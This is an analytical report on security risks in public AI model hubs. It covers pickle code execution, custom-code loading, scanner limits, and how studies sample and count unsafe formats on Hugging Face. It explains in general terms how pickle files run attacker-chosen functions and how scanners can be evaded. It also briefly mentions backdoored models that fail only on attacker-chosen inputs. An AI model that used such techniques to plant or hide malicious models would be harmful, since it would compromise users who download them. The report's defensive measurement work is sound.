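# Measuring Security Risk Across Public AI Model Hubs

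## Model hubs and the risks that can be counted

A model hub is a website that hosts trained AI models for people to download. Hugging Face is the largest, and *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its download records, describes it as the main global platform for sharing open models since 2019. Alibaba runs another, ModelScope. What people download is mostly weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training takes so much computing time that most developers prefer to start from weights somebody else has already trained.

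Programmers have long shared ordinary code in the same way, through registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary packages with model packages. An ordinary package has code, dependencies, documentation, a version and a license. A model package has all of these plus weights, an architecture, training data and performance figures, so more can be missing or wrong. Installing an ordinary package also means running a stranger's code, and someone who loads a model may be doing the same without knowing it.

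When Jiang and colleagues gathered their data, Hugging Face held a little over 60,000 models, fifty times as many as the next largest hub they found. By 2025 it held 1.86 million, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* puts the number of public model repositories at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, a net gain of roughly 2,500 a day. In late October the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (models, datasets and small applications), according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's fall report.

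The three million repositories include multiple versions of the same models. Of the thirty models at the top of Hugging Face's trending list in late October, four were versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017: the original and three that other accounts had compressed or altered. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, merging, adapting or compressing another model, and it can have derivatives itself. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives, over five generations, back to one IBM language model. A fault in a parent repository can therefore recur in many others, so a count of affected repositories can include the same fault many times.

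### From upload to use

A repository is one model's folder on a hub, and its address combines the owner's name and the model's name. The page for IBOU-SEARCH's *ArseneLupin-mini-v1.0*, an English and French classification model, has the usual layout, with a license label near the top, tabs for the documentation and the files, and ready-made commands for running the model.

A developer starts such a repository on their own machine by saving the trained model's weights to one or more files. The way the weights are written is called the serialization format. The developer adds a configuration, a short text file that lists the type of network, the number of layers and other settings needed to rebuild the model. A README page, known as the model card, should describe the model, its training data, its uses and its limits. The uploader also chooses a license label, which is stored in the repository's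 metadata. The label may disagree with the license text, or there may be no license text. The developer then uploads the folder. Hugging Face scans uploaded files, but no one has to approve a model before other people can download it.

Each repository on Hugging Face is a Git repository, which records every change as a new revision. Each revision has a commit hash, a long string of letters and digits that identifies that exact state of the files. The name "main" normally points to the latest revision.

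On the other side, a user needs a single line of Python. With Transformers, Hugging Face's own library and the one that Laufer and colleagues found most often in the metadata, the line looks like this:

`model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("owner/name")`

The library contacts the hub, finds the revision that "main" currently points to, and downloads the configuration. It uses the configuration to determine which kind of network to build. It then downloads the weight files, keeps a copy on the user's disk, builds the network and loads the weights into it. This takes seconds for a small model, and the user never has to open the model card or look at a file.

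The line above specifies a model but no revision. If the owner or someone who breaks into the owner's account changes the files, the same line will fetch the new version. A user can prevent this by adding the commit hash to the call, which is called revision pinning. Pinning matters most in a downstream project, which is any software that loads a model from a hub, because the software may repeat the call on thousands of machines long after its author last looked at the repository.

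### How loading a model can run code

Some weight file formats store only data, as users tend to assume, but pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can store more than that. Pickle spread through machine learning because it is convenient and can store almost anything.

A pickle file is a small program, and loading the file runs it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. Python treats the file as instructions for a simple machine that keeps its intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions put a plain value on the stack. Others import a Python function by name, or call a function already on the stack and put its result there. When the program stops, the object on top of the stack is the loaded model.

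Such instructions have a legitimate use, because some objects cannot be rebuilt from stored values alone and a program has to call a function to rebuild them. A Python class can therefore define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and its arguments. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file when saving the object, and calls the function when loading it. But the format does not limit which function can be named. An attacker can name one that has nothing to do with models, and it will run during loading, before the user has given the model any input. Security researchers have warned about this since at least 2011.

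Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as an alternative. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and file position of each array of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights. The loader reads the header and copies the weights into memory. Since the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, an attacker would need a bug in the loader itself to run code. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has also passed independent security audits.

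Other formats fall in between or serve other purposes. GGUF, introduced in August 2023, is designed to run language models quickly, often on a user's own computer. TorchScript and the older H5 format can contain executable parts. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel allow operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that had used them. Researchers differ on which formats they classify as unsafe, so a figure for "unsafe formats" means little without a list of the formats it counts.

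The risk from a pickle file also depends on the program that opens it, so two users who download the same file can face quite different risks. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, now has a restricted loader, on by default, that permits only a short list of known functions. It blocks many attacks but also rejects some good models, and library authors have responded by switching it off.

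Safetensors does not protect against a second route, custom code. The Transformers library includes code for many kinds of network, but a developer whose design is too new to be included puts the necessary Python files in the repository next to the weights. An entry in the configuration directs the library to these files, which the user's computer has to run before the model can work.

Transformers runs Python code from a model's repository only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True` in the line that loads the model. The flag permits whatever Python the model calls for at that revision, and the code runs with the same access to files and the network as the user's own programs. If the user doesn't pin a revision, the flag also permits code added later. So even if a repository offers its weights only in safetensors and passes every file-format check, loading the model can still run a stranger's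 code on the user's machine.

### Weakness, flag, attack and harm

Figures about model hubs often mix up four things that differ greatly in seriousness. A weakness is a feature that could let harmful code through, such as a pickle file or a requirement for custom code. A flag is a scanner's warning about a particular file. An attack is harmful content that somebody planted on purpose and an investigator has confirmed. Harm is the damage to a person or organization when an attack succeeds.

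A model can have a security weakness and be flagged by a scanner without being malicious. One example is ner-english-fast, a model with over a million downloads that picks out the names of people and places in English text. It comes from the makers of a language library called flair. Its weights are stored in pickle, which is a weakness, and flair makes this worse by switching off PyTorch's restricted loader, because flair models need functions that are not on the loader's permitted list. Hugging Face's scanner also marks some of the functions in the file as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues checked the model's operations by hand against flair's source code and concluded that the model was benign. It would still be included in a count of unsafe files or a count of suspicious ones.

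Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details about the user's computer, stole login credentials or gave an outsider remote control. But confirming an attack takes the kind of manual reading that the flair model needed, and nobody can do that for three million repositories. Even to build a test set of 84 malicious models, Kellas and colleagues combined real ones with synthetic ones.

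Most studies measure weaknesses and flags because these are easy to count. A program can collect file names or the hub's own scan results from one repository after another. Harm is the hardest to count because it occurs on the user's machine, where neither the hub nor the researcher can see it. Download counts are a poor substitute. An automated test that downloads the same model every night raises the count each time, while a company that keeps an internal copy may add one download and serve the model to thousands of employees.

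Scanners can miss attacks, so finding many weaknesses but few confirmed attacks does not prove that the danger is slight. Scanners check for functions on a list of forbidden names, and an attacker can choose a function that the list lacks or reach a forbidden one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two harmful test models in these ways, and both got past two leading scanners. Some attacks leave no trace in the file format. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier research on models that do well on standard tests and go wrong only on inputs the attacker chose. Such a model can be stored in a safetensors file and have an excellent model card.

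### What researchers count

Much of what researchers have measured on hubs is hygiene, meaning the ordinary upkeep of repositories and of the software that loads from them. Hygiene covers whether the weights are in a format that cannot run code, whether the documentation and license are present and correct, and whether a project specifies the exact version it uses and replaces it when it is out of date. Most poor hygiene probably comes from habit, haste or old files that nobody has converted, and it is not evidence of bad intent.

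Some of these matters have little to do with malicious code. A missing license exposes a company to a legal dispute, and a thin model card leaves users unable to tell what a model was trained on or where it fails. They still affect security, because users who can't establish where a model came from have little basis for deciding whether to trust it. The twelve Hugging Face users Jiang and colleagues interviewed complained of missing information, security risks, and models that performed worse than their owners claimed.

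| Quantity | What researchers count | What the count is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe formats | Repositories with weights in a format that can run code | A weakness |
| Scanner results | Files or repositories that a scanner marks | A flag, or an attack once somebody confirms it |
| Custom code | Models that need Python files from their own repository | A weakness |
| Model cards | Repositories with no card, or with gaps and errors in it | Poor documentation |
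| License labels | Missing or wrong labels, and derivatives that drop the parent's terms | Legal exposure |
| Revision pinning | Downstream projects that load a model without naming a commit | A weakness in the user's software |
| Continued use | Flagged, outdated or deleted models that projects still call for | Exposure that lasts |

These counts mean little unless we know how many people use the repositories. An unsafe file does no harm if nobody opens it, and most models on Hugging Face have very few downloads. The hub also matters, because hubs differ in what they scan and what they let users upload. Percentages depend on which repositories were examined. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of repositories in March 2025, but they looked only at the 16,661 with at least 1,000 downloads a month, which were less than 1% of the models on Hugging Face.

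## How researchers sample and measure a hub

To count anything on a hub, a researcher first needs a list of its repositories. Hugging Face provides one through its API, which lets a program request the hub's records directly. The researcher's program then fetches details about each repository, downloads some of the files and sorts them into categories. Some questions also need information from outside the hub. Each step involves choices, some of which greatly change the final percentage.

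### From a listing to a count

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) listed every public model repository on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026, for *Learning From the Best*, a study of what popular models have in common. Their program requested 1,000 models at a time and followed the next-page address in each reply until it reached the end of the list, after about 2,670 pages. It recorded the name, creation time, downloads and likes of 2,669,509 repositories.

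Collecting details takes longer because it requires several requests per model instead of one per thousand models. For every model, Wu and colleagues requested a fuller record, a list of the files with their sizes, and the model card, for a total of about eight million requests. The hub limits how fast a program can send requests. *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch, 2024) describes running many requests in parallel to cover 380,000 models, while taking care not to exceed the limit.

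Researchers can answer many questions from a file list without downloading anything. Wu and colleagues, for instance, calculated each model's size by adding up its file sizes. But researchers have to download a file to see what it contains, and weights are huge. *PeaTMOSS* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of models and the software that uses them. The dataset's records take up 7.12 gigabytes, but including the files of about 14,000 models and the code of 28,575 GitHub projects brings the total to 48.2 terabytes. Researchers who look inside files therefore usually work with a small part of the hub.

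Researchers next classify the files by format. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) copied 4,023 repositories and searched them for sixteen common model file extensions. Because an extension such as .bin reveals little about the format, they also checked the bytes. They recognized safetensors by its JSON header. A file that starts with the letters PK is a zip archive, and its contents show whether PyTorch or NumPy produced it. A first byte of hexadecimal 80 indicates pickle or a closely related format.

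Other properties need rougher rules. Hugging Face has no single field that records whether a model is quantized, meaning compressed by storing its weights with less precision, so Wu and colleagues searched names and tags for words such as "gguf" and "4bit" and excluded words such as "unquantized". They then compared the results with the web pages of 30 randomly chosen models. A check that small will catch common errors but can easily miss rare ones.

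The last step is to link the models to outside data. Laufer and colleagues, for example, looked up the research papers that models cite. *PeaTMOSS* (Jiang, Jones and colleagues, 2023) searched GitHub code for commands that load particular models.

Researchers also filter the models they collect. Wu and colleagues removed nine duplicate entries and every model less than about 180 days old, which left 1,935,844. They then dropped repositories smaller than 300 MiB, many of which had no model files, leaving 967,002, and those with fewer than two likes, leaving 66,909. These filters make sense in a comparison of popular and unpopular models, since a week-old model has had no time to become popular. But the final set is 2.5% of the original listing, and even its "unpopular" models have more likes than most models on the hub.

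### Ready-made datasets

Hugging Face advises researchers to start from an existing snapshot and to use the API when they need custom or live data. One such snapshot is HFCommunity, a database that held more than 250,000 repositories in 2023. That year, in *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot proposed to test whether the hub was a good source for research. *PTMTorrent* (2023) describes a smaller collection that puts models from five hubs into a common layout. PeaTMOSS followed later in 2023, and Laufer and colleagues released their dataset of nearly two million models in 2025.

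| Dataset | Date of the data | What it holds | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFCommunity | Latest release October 1, 2024 | Records, file changes and discussions for models, datasets and small applications | Structured details from model cards; software that uses the models |
| PTMTorrent | Published March 2023 | 15,913 model packages from five hubs | The less-downloaded 90% of Hugging Face models |
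| PeaTMOSS | July–August 2023 | Records of 281,638 models, full copies of 14,296, and 44,337 links from GitHub projects to models | Full copies of the other models |
| Laufer and colleagues' dataset | 2025 | Metadata and model cards for 1.86 million models, with the parents that uploaders declared | Weights, configuration files and undeclared parents |

The older datasets are now historical baselines. PeaTMOSS has 281,276 models from Hugging Face and 362 from PyTorch Hub. Its Hugging Face models equal about 9% of that hub's count in October 2026. In *SEMODS*, González, Franch and Martínez-Fernández (2026) identified 3,427 Hugging Face models for software engineering tasks, but found only 244 of them in PeaTMOSS and 990 in HFCommunity. They attribute the small overlap partly to the datasets' age and partly to their own inclusion of less popular models. Even the 2025 dataset lacks at least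 40% of the repositories that Hugging Face listed in October 2026.

Old snapshots are still valuable for measuring change, because the hub does not preserve past download counts. As Castaño and colleagues point out, a researcher who wants a history of downloads has to collect the figures repeatedly. But a baseline needs a reliable date, and the dates given for PTMTorrent conflict. *What do we know about Hugging Face* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) dates its data to August 2023 in one passage and May 2023 in another, both later than the paper that introduced the dataset. The 2024 PeaTMOSS paper uses PTMTorrent as its source for August 2022, and says Hugging Face had 124,000 models at that time. Yet *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* describes an attempt to copy every model on the hub in that same month, which yielded 63,182. Depending on which figure is right, the hub either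 doubled or more than quadrupled in the following year.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Suppose a hub has ten repositories, and a weight file counts as unsafe if it is in pickle format. Two large repositories use pickle, and the other eight use safetensors.

| Repositories | Format | Weight files in each | Monthly downloads of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pickle | 4 | 400 |
| 8 | Safetensors | 1 | 25 |

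Two of the ten repositories are unsafe, or 20%. Eight of the sixteen weight files are pickle, so 50% of the files are unsafe. The two pickle repositories get 800 of the hub's 1,000 monthly downloads, so 80% of downloads are unsafe. A researcher who examined only the two most popular repositories would report that 100% of repositories are unsafe.

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The share of repositories shows how uploaders behave. The share of downloads is closer to what users are exposed to, although a download is not the same as a user. The share of files is mostly useful to people who have to scan or convert files, and it gives extra weight to models split into many files.

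Researchers can easily confuse a share of files with a share of models. Casey and colleagues found that 59% of the model files they examined were in formats they considered unsafe, but they summarize this as 59% of models. Their 22,834 files came from 4,023 repositories, an average of nearly six each, so the share of repositories containing such files could be quite different.

Researchers who sample "popular" models also need to define the term. Wu and colleagues ranked their 66,909 models by downloads and by likes, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36, where 1 means identical order. A top 1,000 by likes would therefore include many models missing from a top 1,000 by downloads.

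### Sampling error and selection

If a researcher examines a random sample instead of the whole hub, the result will differ somewhat from the true figure by chance. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

*e* = *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Here *p* is the share found in the sample, *n* is the number of repositories sampled, and *z* depends on the chosen confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 2.33 for 98%). The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half. Quadrupling the sample halves the margin. The size of the hub hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

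Casey and colleagues retrieved the records of all 555,755 models on Hugging Face on March 18, 2024, sorted them by downloads and took the top 4,023. They state that this sample size gives a 98% confidence level with a 2% margin of error. That would be correct for a random sample, where the formula gives a margin of 1.8 percentage points with *n* at 4,023 and *p* at one half, but they selected these models by download count.

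But Casey and colleagues took the top 4,023 models on the list, not a random sample. The formula describes how much results vary from one random draw to the next, whereas anyone who repeated their procedure on the same list would get the same models. Their result is a complete count of the top 0.7% of the hub, so it has no sampling error. The formula doesn't measure how far the other 99.3% differ from that group. The gap could be two points or forty, and adding a few thousand more top models would not necessarily shrink it.

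Some evidence links popularity to file format. In Wu and colleagues' data from 2026, the most-downloaded tenth of models used safetensors somewhat more often than the bottom 80%. Although the difference was small and their filters had already removed most of the hub, the difference is a reason not to treat the most popular models as typical.

Using files as the unit of analysis would cause another problem even in a random sample of repositories. Files from the same repository often share a format, so six files from one repository provide less information than six from different repositories. A margin of error calculated as if all 22,834 files were independent would be too narrow.

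Castaño and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which the researcher divides the models into groups by field (such as language or images), file size and popularity, then draws at random from each group in proportion to its share of the hub. A researcher who wants extra popular models can take more of them and correct for it by weighting. In the invented hub, popular repositories are 20% of the total and all unsafe, and the rest are all safe, so the weighted result is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0% = 20%, which is correct. *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories* (2024) uses HFCommunity to illustrate samples that are representative in one or two variables. González and colleagues drew a separate random sample for each type of software activity, sized for 95% confidence and a 5% margin of error, and labeled 1,346 models by hand.

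Random samples are much less useful for finding something rare. To check their method for detecting malicious models, Casey and colleagues read through 383 randomly chosen models and found none that it had missed. The formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when *p* is zero. A common rule of thumb is that if *n* random cases include no hits, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 383 models that is 0.8%, so about a hundred malicious models could have gone unnoticed in a set the size of the one they had tested, which held 12,973 models.

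### Gaps and double counting

Even a full listing includes only what uploaders and the hub recorded. Uploaders write much of the metadata and often leave fields blank. When Wu and colleagues sorted models by task, about a third were classified as "Other", mostly because the uploaders had not named a task. Laufer and colleagues could trace a derivative to its parent only if the uploader had declared the connection, so a model with no declared parent may still be a derivative. They also warn that when Hugging Face changes its forms or automatic text, the metadata changes too. A researcher could mistake this for a change in the models.

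Hugging Face began recording creation dates on March 2, 2022, and gave every model that already existed that same date. A chart of new models over time would therefore show a large false spike on that day, and ages calculated from these dates make the oldest models look younger than they are. A repository's first commit may give a better date.

Deleted repositories are a bigger problem for security research. A snapshot contains only what is on the hub that day, and a malicious model is more likely than most to be removed once somebody reports it. A snapshot is therefore likely to contain fewer malicious models than people could have downloaded over the preceding year. Comparing two snapshots shows which models have gone, but misses any that were uploaded and removed between them. Repositories can also change during a crawl. In the August 2022 copy of Hugging Face, which took two days, 186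 downloads failed, and *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* suggests that owners had renamed the models in the meantime.

Duplicates inflate counts. Wu and colleagues removed nine repeated entries with the same name, but a mirror, a copy of a model under another account, has its own name and stays in the data. Researchers can find exact copies by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, but converting or compressing the weights changes the hash. González and colleagues looked for near-identical documentation to avoid counting a model more than once. Whether to merge copies depends on the question. A study of where users might download a pickle file would count ten mirrors separately, while a study of how often uploaders choose pickle would count them once.

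Private repositories do not appear in public listings. *The AI Community Building the Future* (2024), an analysis of development activity on Hugging Face, excludes them to respect users' privacy settings. Gated models, which require users to accept terms or request access, can appear in listings even when their files are inaccessible. Wu and colleagues' final filter for restricted and broken repositories removed nothing, perhaps because an earlier step had already excluded them. Nobody can tell from public data whether companies take more care with the models they keep private.

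### Testing earlier claims about Hugging Face

By 2024 researchers had made many claims about how people use Hugging Face, some of them based only on interviews or single cases. Jones and colleagues reviewed this literature and tried to test the claims that lacked quantitative evidence. They selected 18 papers, extracted 256 claims, discarded the less relevant ones and merged those that overlapped, which left twelve. Four of the twelve had not been measured at large scale, although the paper gives the number as five in places.

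One claim was that the Transformers library helps models evolve. Jones and colleagues reasoned that if this was true, people who made derivatives would keep using it. They took parent models that supported Transformers and at least one other library, and calculated:

preservation rate = direct derivatives that support Transformers / all direct derivatives of those parents

The rate was over 80%, the highest of any library. Safetensors, which the metadata lists as a library, also had a high rate, and Jones and colleagues took this as a sign that developers were prioritizing security. The data don't establish this, because software that saves models in safetensors by default would produce the same pattern even if its users never thought about security. The calculation also pools all derivatives, so a few parent models with thousands of derivatives can dominate the result. Continued use of a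 library also does not show that the library improved anything.

Jones and colleagues also tested the claim that popularity influences people's choice of model more than maintenance or quality does. They expected that, if this were true, popular models would stay popular. They compared the 1,000 most-downloaded models at four dates between June 2022 and April 2024, and about half the list changed each time. The four lists contained 2,535 different models, compared with 1,127 packages in the equivalent lists for npm. This is strong evidence of turnover, but the lists came from different datasets, one of which, PTMTorrent, has an uncertain date, so a yearly rate calculated from them would be unreliable.

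They also tested whether popular models had more derivatives and found a weak link. On the fitted line, a model with ten times the downloads had only about 40% more derivatives. The claim was about how popularity relates to maintenance or quality, which neither test examined.

In the third test, which covered documentation, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 check model cards for five sections, such as limitations and training details, and combined the result with a count of the available metadata. The 1,000 most popular models scored significantly higher than the 1,000 least popular. However, both groups came from the 15,000 most-downloaded models, which accounted for about 99% of downloads, so even the "least popular" were much more popular than the typical model on the hub. Wu and colleagues also found in 2026 that popular models had longer model cards. In both cases, it is unclear whether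 the documentation or the popularity came first, since owners may write better documentation because a model has become popular.

Jones and colleagues did not test the fourth claim, that people choose models for their architecture, performance, reproducibility and portability. They found it too imprecise to measure.

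## How many models are stored in formats that can run code

Estimates of how much of Hugging Face uses unsafe formats range from 9% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 to 59% of files in popular repositories in March 2024. Newer repositories use pickle much less, but part of the gap arises because researchers disagree about which formats are unsafe, and because some count files while others count repositories.

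### Sorting files into formats

The quickest way to classify a file is by its extension. Kellas and colleagues treated seven extensions as pickle. Four of them (.pkl, .pickle, .joblib and .dill) belong to pickle and its close relatives, and the other three (.pt, .pth and .bin) are common for PyTorch models. They put others, including .ckpt, .nemo, .npy, .h5 and .onnx, in a separate category. Extensions are unreliable, however. A .bin file may not be pickle, and a .ckpt file may well be a PyTorch model in pickle, so this method can both overcount and undercount pickle files.

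Checking the bytes, as Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli did, gives a better answer. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) used similar tests in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. They distinguished TorchScript from ordinary PyTorch archives by looking for contents such as a file named constants.pkl, and recognized joblib, dill and PyTorch files by text that those programs leave inside. These tests can still miss some pickle files, because the oldest versions of pickle do not write the first byte that normally marks the format.

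Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *DITTO*. They began with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. Hugging Face's pickle scanner had results for 8,859 of these, which they accepted as proof that they were pickle files. They tested the other 1,266 themselves, for example by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container and opening NumPy files with pickle disabled. Of these, 685 needed pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. Relying on extensions alone would therefore have inflated the count by about 6%. The error could be larger, because almost half of the files they tested did not need pickle, and they did not test the 8,859 with scanner results.

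Researchers disagree about which formats count as unsafe. Guo (2026) tracked 41 formats across 56,533 Hugging Face models. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) rated fifteen formats and considered NumPy, ONNX and GGUF safe. They rated H5 as partly vulnerable because a Keras model in that format can include a layer that runs custom Python. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, whose 2024 count produced the 59% figure, classed NumPy, ONNX and H5 as unsafe, along with pickle.

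| Format | Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli | Zhao and colleagues | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle and its variants, including most PyTorch files | Unsafe | Unsafe | Pickle | Pickle, if confirmed |
| NumPy | Unsafe | Safe | Other | Pickle, if the file needs it to load |
| ONNX | Unsafe | Safe | Other | Left out |
| Keras H5 | Unsafe | Partly unsafe | Other | Left out |

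Reasonable people differ on whether NumPy's file format is safe. A NumPy file normally holds plain numbers, and reading it runs no code. But NumPy uses pickle to save an array of Python objects, and such a file can run code if the user allows pickle when opening it. Whether someone calls the format safe therefore depends on whether they consider everything it permits or only what happens when a user opens a typical file.

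### Pickle in popular repositories, 2023 to 2025

Kellas and colleagues measured Hugging Face at ten dates between January 2023 and March 2025. At each date, they recorded which formats were in repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They reused data from PTMTorrent and HFCommunity for the seven dates in 2023 and collected their own in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025, leaving a gap of about ten months between the two sets. The number of repositories that met this threshold rose at every date, from 2,296 to 16,661.

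In March 2025, about 44.9% of the repositories (roughly 7,480) contained at least one pickle file. Users downloaded these repositories 2.1 billion times a month. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors accounted for 1.7 billion of the downloads, and pickle-only repositories for more than 400 million. Repositories with only safetensors or only GGUF had far fewer downloads than those with pickle.

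Popular models did not seem less likely to be pickle-only. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 29 came only in pickle format. Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel together released more than 500 pickle-only models.

The share of pickle-only repositories is uncertain because Kellas and colleagues give two conflicting figures. They report that 21% of models were exclusively in pickle, which would be about 3,500 of the 16,661 repositories. When they describe a later test, they give the number of pickle-only repositories in the survey as 4,553, or 27.3%. They do not explain the difference of roughly 1,050 repositories. The larger number might include repositories that have pickle alongside H5 or another format from the "other" category, or repositories from earlier dates in the survey. Without the underlying data, the safest estimate is that between a fifth and just over a quarter of popular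 repositories were pickle-only.

Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle roughly quadrupled over the two years of the survey, from a starting figure of 500 million given in *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between pickle implementations. The number of repositories in the survey grew sevenfold over the same period. With the hub growing that quickly, downloads of nearly everything would have risen, so the increase does not mean that users were coming to prefer pickle.

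The 44.9% also includes some repositories whose weights are in safetensors, because people who fine-tune a model often upload a small pickle file that records the training settings. Kellas and colleagues found such files in derivatives of Llama-4, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1, although the developers of the original models had released them in safetensors. A program can load the weights without opening the settings file, but the file can run code if somebody does open it.

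### The 59% figure from 2024

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli examined 22,834 model files in March 2024 and classified 13,466 of them, or 59%, as unsafe. That figure is now more than two years old, and it includes formats that other researchers consider safe:

| Format | Files | Share of all 22,834 files |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and its variants | 8,609 | 37.7% |
| NumPy | 2,357 | 10.3% |
| ONNX | 1,919 | 8.4% |
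| H5 | 581 | 2.5% |
| Total classed as unsafe | 13,466 | 59.0% |

Without NumPy, ONNX and H5, pickle's share is 37.7% of files. A year later, Kellas and colleagues found pickle in a higher share of repositories, 44.9%, which is odd if pickle was in decline. Most of the difference could come from counting repositories instead of files. A repository with one pickle file and one safetensors file counts as containing pickle, but only half of its files are pickle.

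Suppose there are 1,000 repositories in the proportions that Kellas and colleagues found, taking 27.3% as the pickle-only share. Each repository has one file per format. For simplicity, repositories with pickle have at most one other format, and those without pickle have one file each.

| Type of repository | Repositories | Pickle files | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle only | 273 | 273 | 0 |
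| Pickle and one other format | 176 | 176 | 176 |
| No pickle | 551 | 0 | 551 |
| Total | 1,000 | 449 | 727 |

Pickle is in 449 of the 1,000 repositories (44.9%) but makes up 449 of the 1,176 files (38.2%). If the pickle-only share were 21%, pickle would make up 36.2% of files. Both file shares are close to the 37.7% in the 2024 count. This shows that the two studies' results can both be right, although the match is partly luck, because the real repositories in the 2024 count averaged nearly six files each and the studies cover different dates.

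Both studies looked only at popular models, but Zhao and colleagues covered nearly the whole hub in July 2024, with 705,991 repositories, of which 133,058 had no model files. They counted 335,893 cases of PyTorch extensions and 26,696 of other pickle extensions, together about 55% of all the formats they recorded. A repository with both pickle and safetensors counts twice in that total. If they recorded each format once per repository, between 59% and 63% of the repositories with model files contained pickle, or 48% to 51% of all repositories.

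Kellas and colleagues say their 44.9% is in line with earlier estimates of 41% to 55%, which they attribute to these two studies. But their figure is a share of repositories, while those studies counted files and formats.

### Why repositories keep both formats

Most older repositories that offer both formats probably began with pickle, and someone later added a safetensors copy without removing the original. Owners have good reasons to keep the pickle file, since deleting it would break any program that loads it by name, and some old software cannot read safetensors. The repository for Meta's Llama-3.1, for example, has its main weights in safetensors and a pickle backup in a folder called "original".

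The library mainly determines which file a user's software opens. Transformers looks for safetensors first and falls back on pickle if it finds none. Adding `use_safetensors=True` to the line that loads the model prevents the fallback, so loading fails if there is no safetensors file. A library built around pickle, such as flair, opens the pickle file. PyTorch code copied from a model card opens whichever file is named in the code.

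The hub counts downloads by repository, so we can't tell from its figures which format people loaded. In March 2025, anywhere from a few hundred million to about two billion monthly downloads could have led to someone opening a pickle file. The true number was probably well below the top of that range because Transformers loads safetensors files by default. The pickle copies still matter because an attacker who gains access to a repository could replace the pickle file and leave the safetensors file alone, and anyone who checked only the safetensors file would see nothing wrong.

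### Converting old models to safetensors

Hugging Face has a tool that converts PyTorch models to safetensors. A user enters a repository's address, and the tool loads the PyTorch file and writes the weights to a new file called model.safetensors. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can merge, close or ignore. Anyone can request a conversion of any public repository, so many owners receive pull requests they didn't ask for.

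The tool has to open a pickle file to convert it. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer described how an attacker could exploit this with a malicious model and hijack the conversion service.

Casey, Damian and colleagues studied whether owners of older models were switching to safetensors. Out of nearly a million repositories, they selected the 1,032 that were created before safetensors came out in September 2022 and last changed in 2024. They then identified the format of each model file added or changed in 4,889 commits. Safetensors appeared in only 418 of these commits, or 9%.

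The earliest conversion came six days after the format's release, when a contributor to the safetensors project added it by hand to two well-known models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Of the 418 commits, 95.7% merged a pull request from the conversion tool. 131 of the conversions happened on a single day, March 27, 2024. Casey, Damian and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face had just released a version of the tool that fixed the HiddenLayer problem, but they found no direct evidence for this.

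Of the repositories that used the tool, 98.7% kept the old PyTorch files, and PyTorch's format was still the most common one in these repositories in 2024. Adding safetensors files lowers the PyTorch format's share of files even when no old file is removed, so the falling share that Casey, Damian and colleagues cite doesn't by itself show that safetensors is replacing it.

They also collected 43,596 of the tool's pull requests, which covered 35,094 repositories. Owners had merged 13.9% of the requests, 83.5% were still open, and the rest had presumably been closed without merging. The proportion merged rose from 12.7% for 2023 to 30.6% for 2024. For requests by Hugging Face staff, it was 93%.

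Neglect is at least as likely a reason for the open pull requests as the one Casey, Damian and colleagues give, which is that most developers do not trust the tool or do not want to use it. Many people upload a model once and never return to it, so they may not have seen the request. Only 27 of the pull requests had at least two comments from human developers, so there is little evidence of what owners thought.

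In those discussions, people mainly wanted to check that the converted model still worked. Some reported corrupted files that crashed on loading, missing files, and models that performed worse after conversion. One user of a fine-tuned model got the output of the original model instead. Hugging Face developers acknowledged that safetensors could cause problems because it handles weights shared between parts of a network differently from PyTorch. The tool compared the outputs of the two versions but not the values inside the network.

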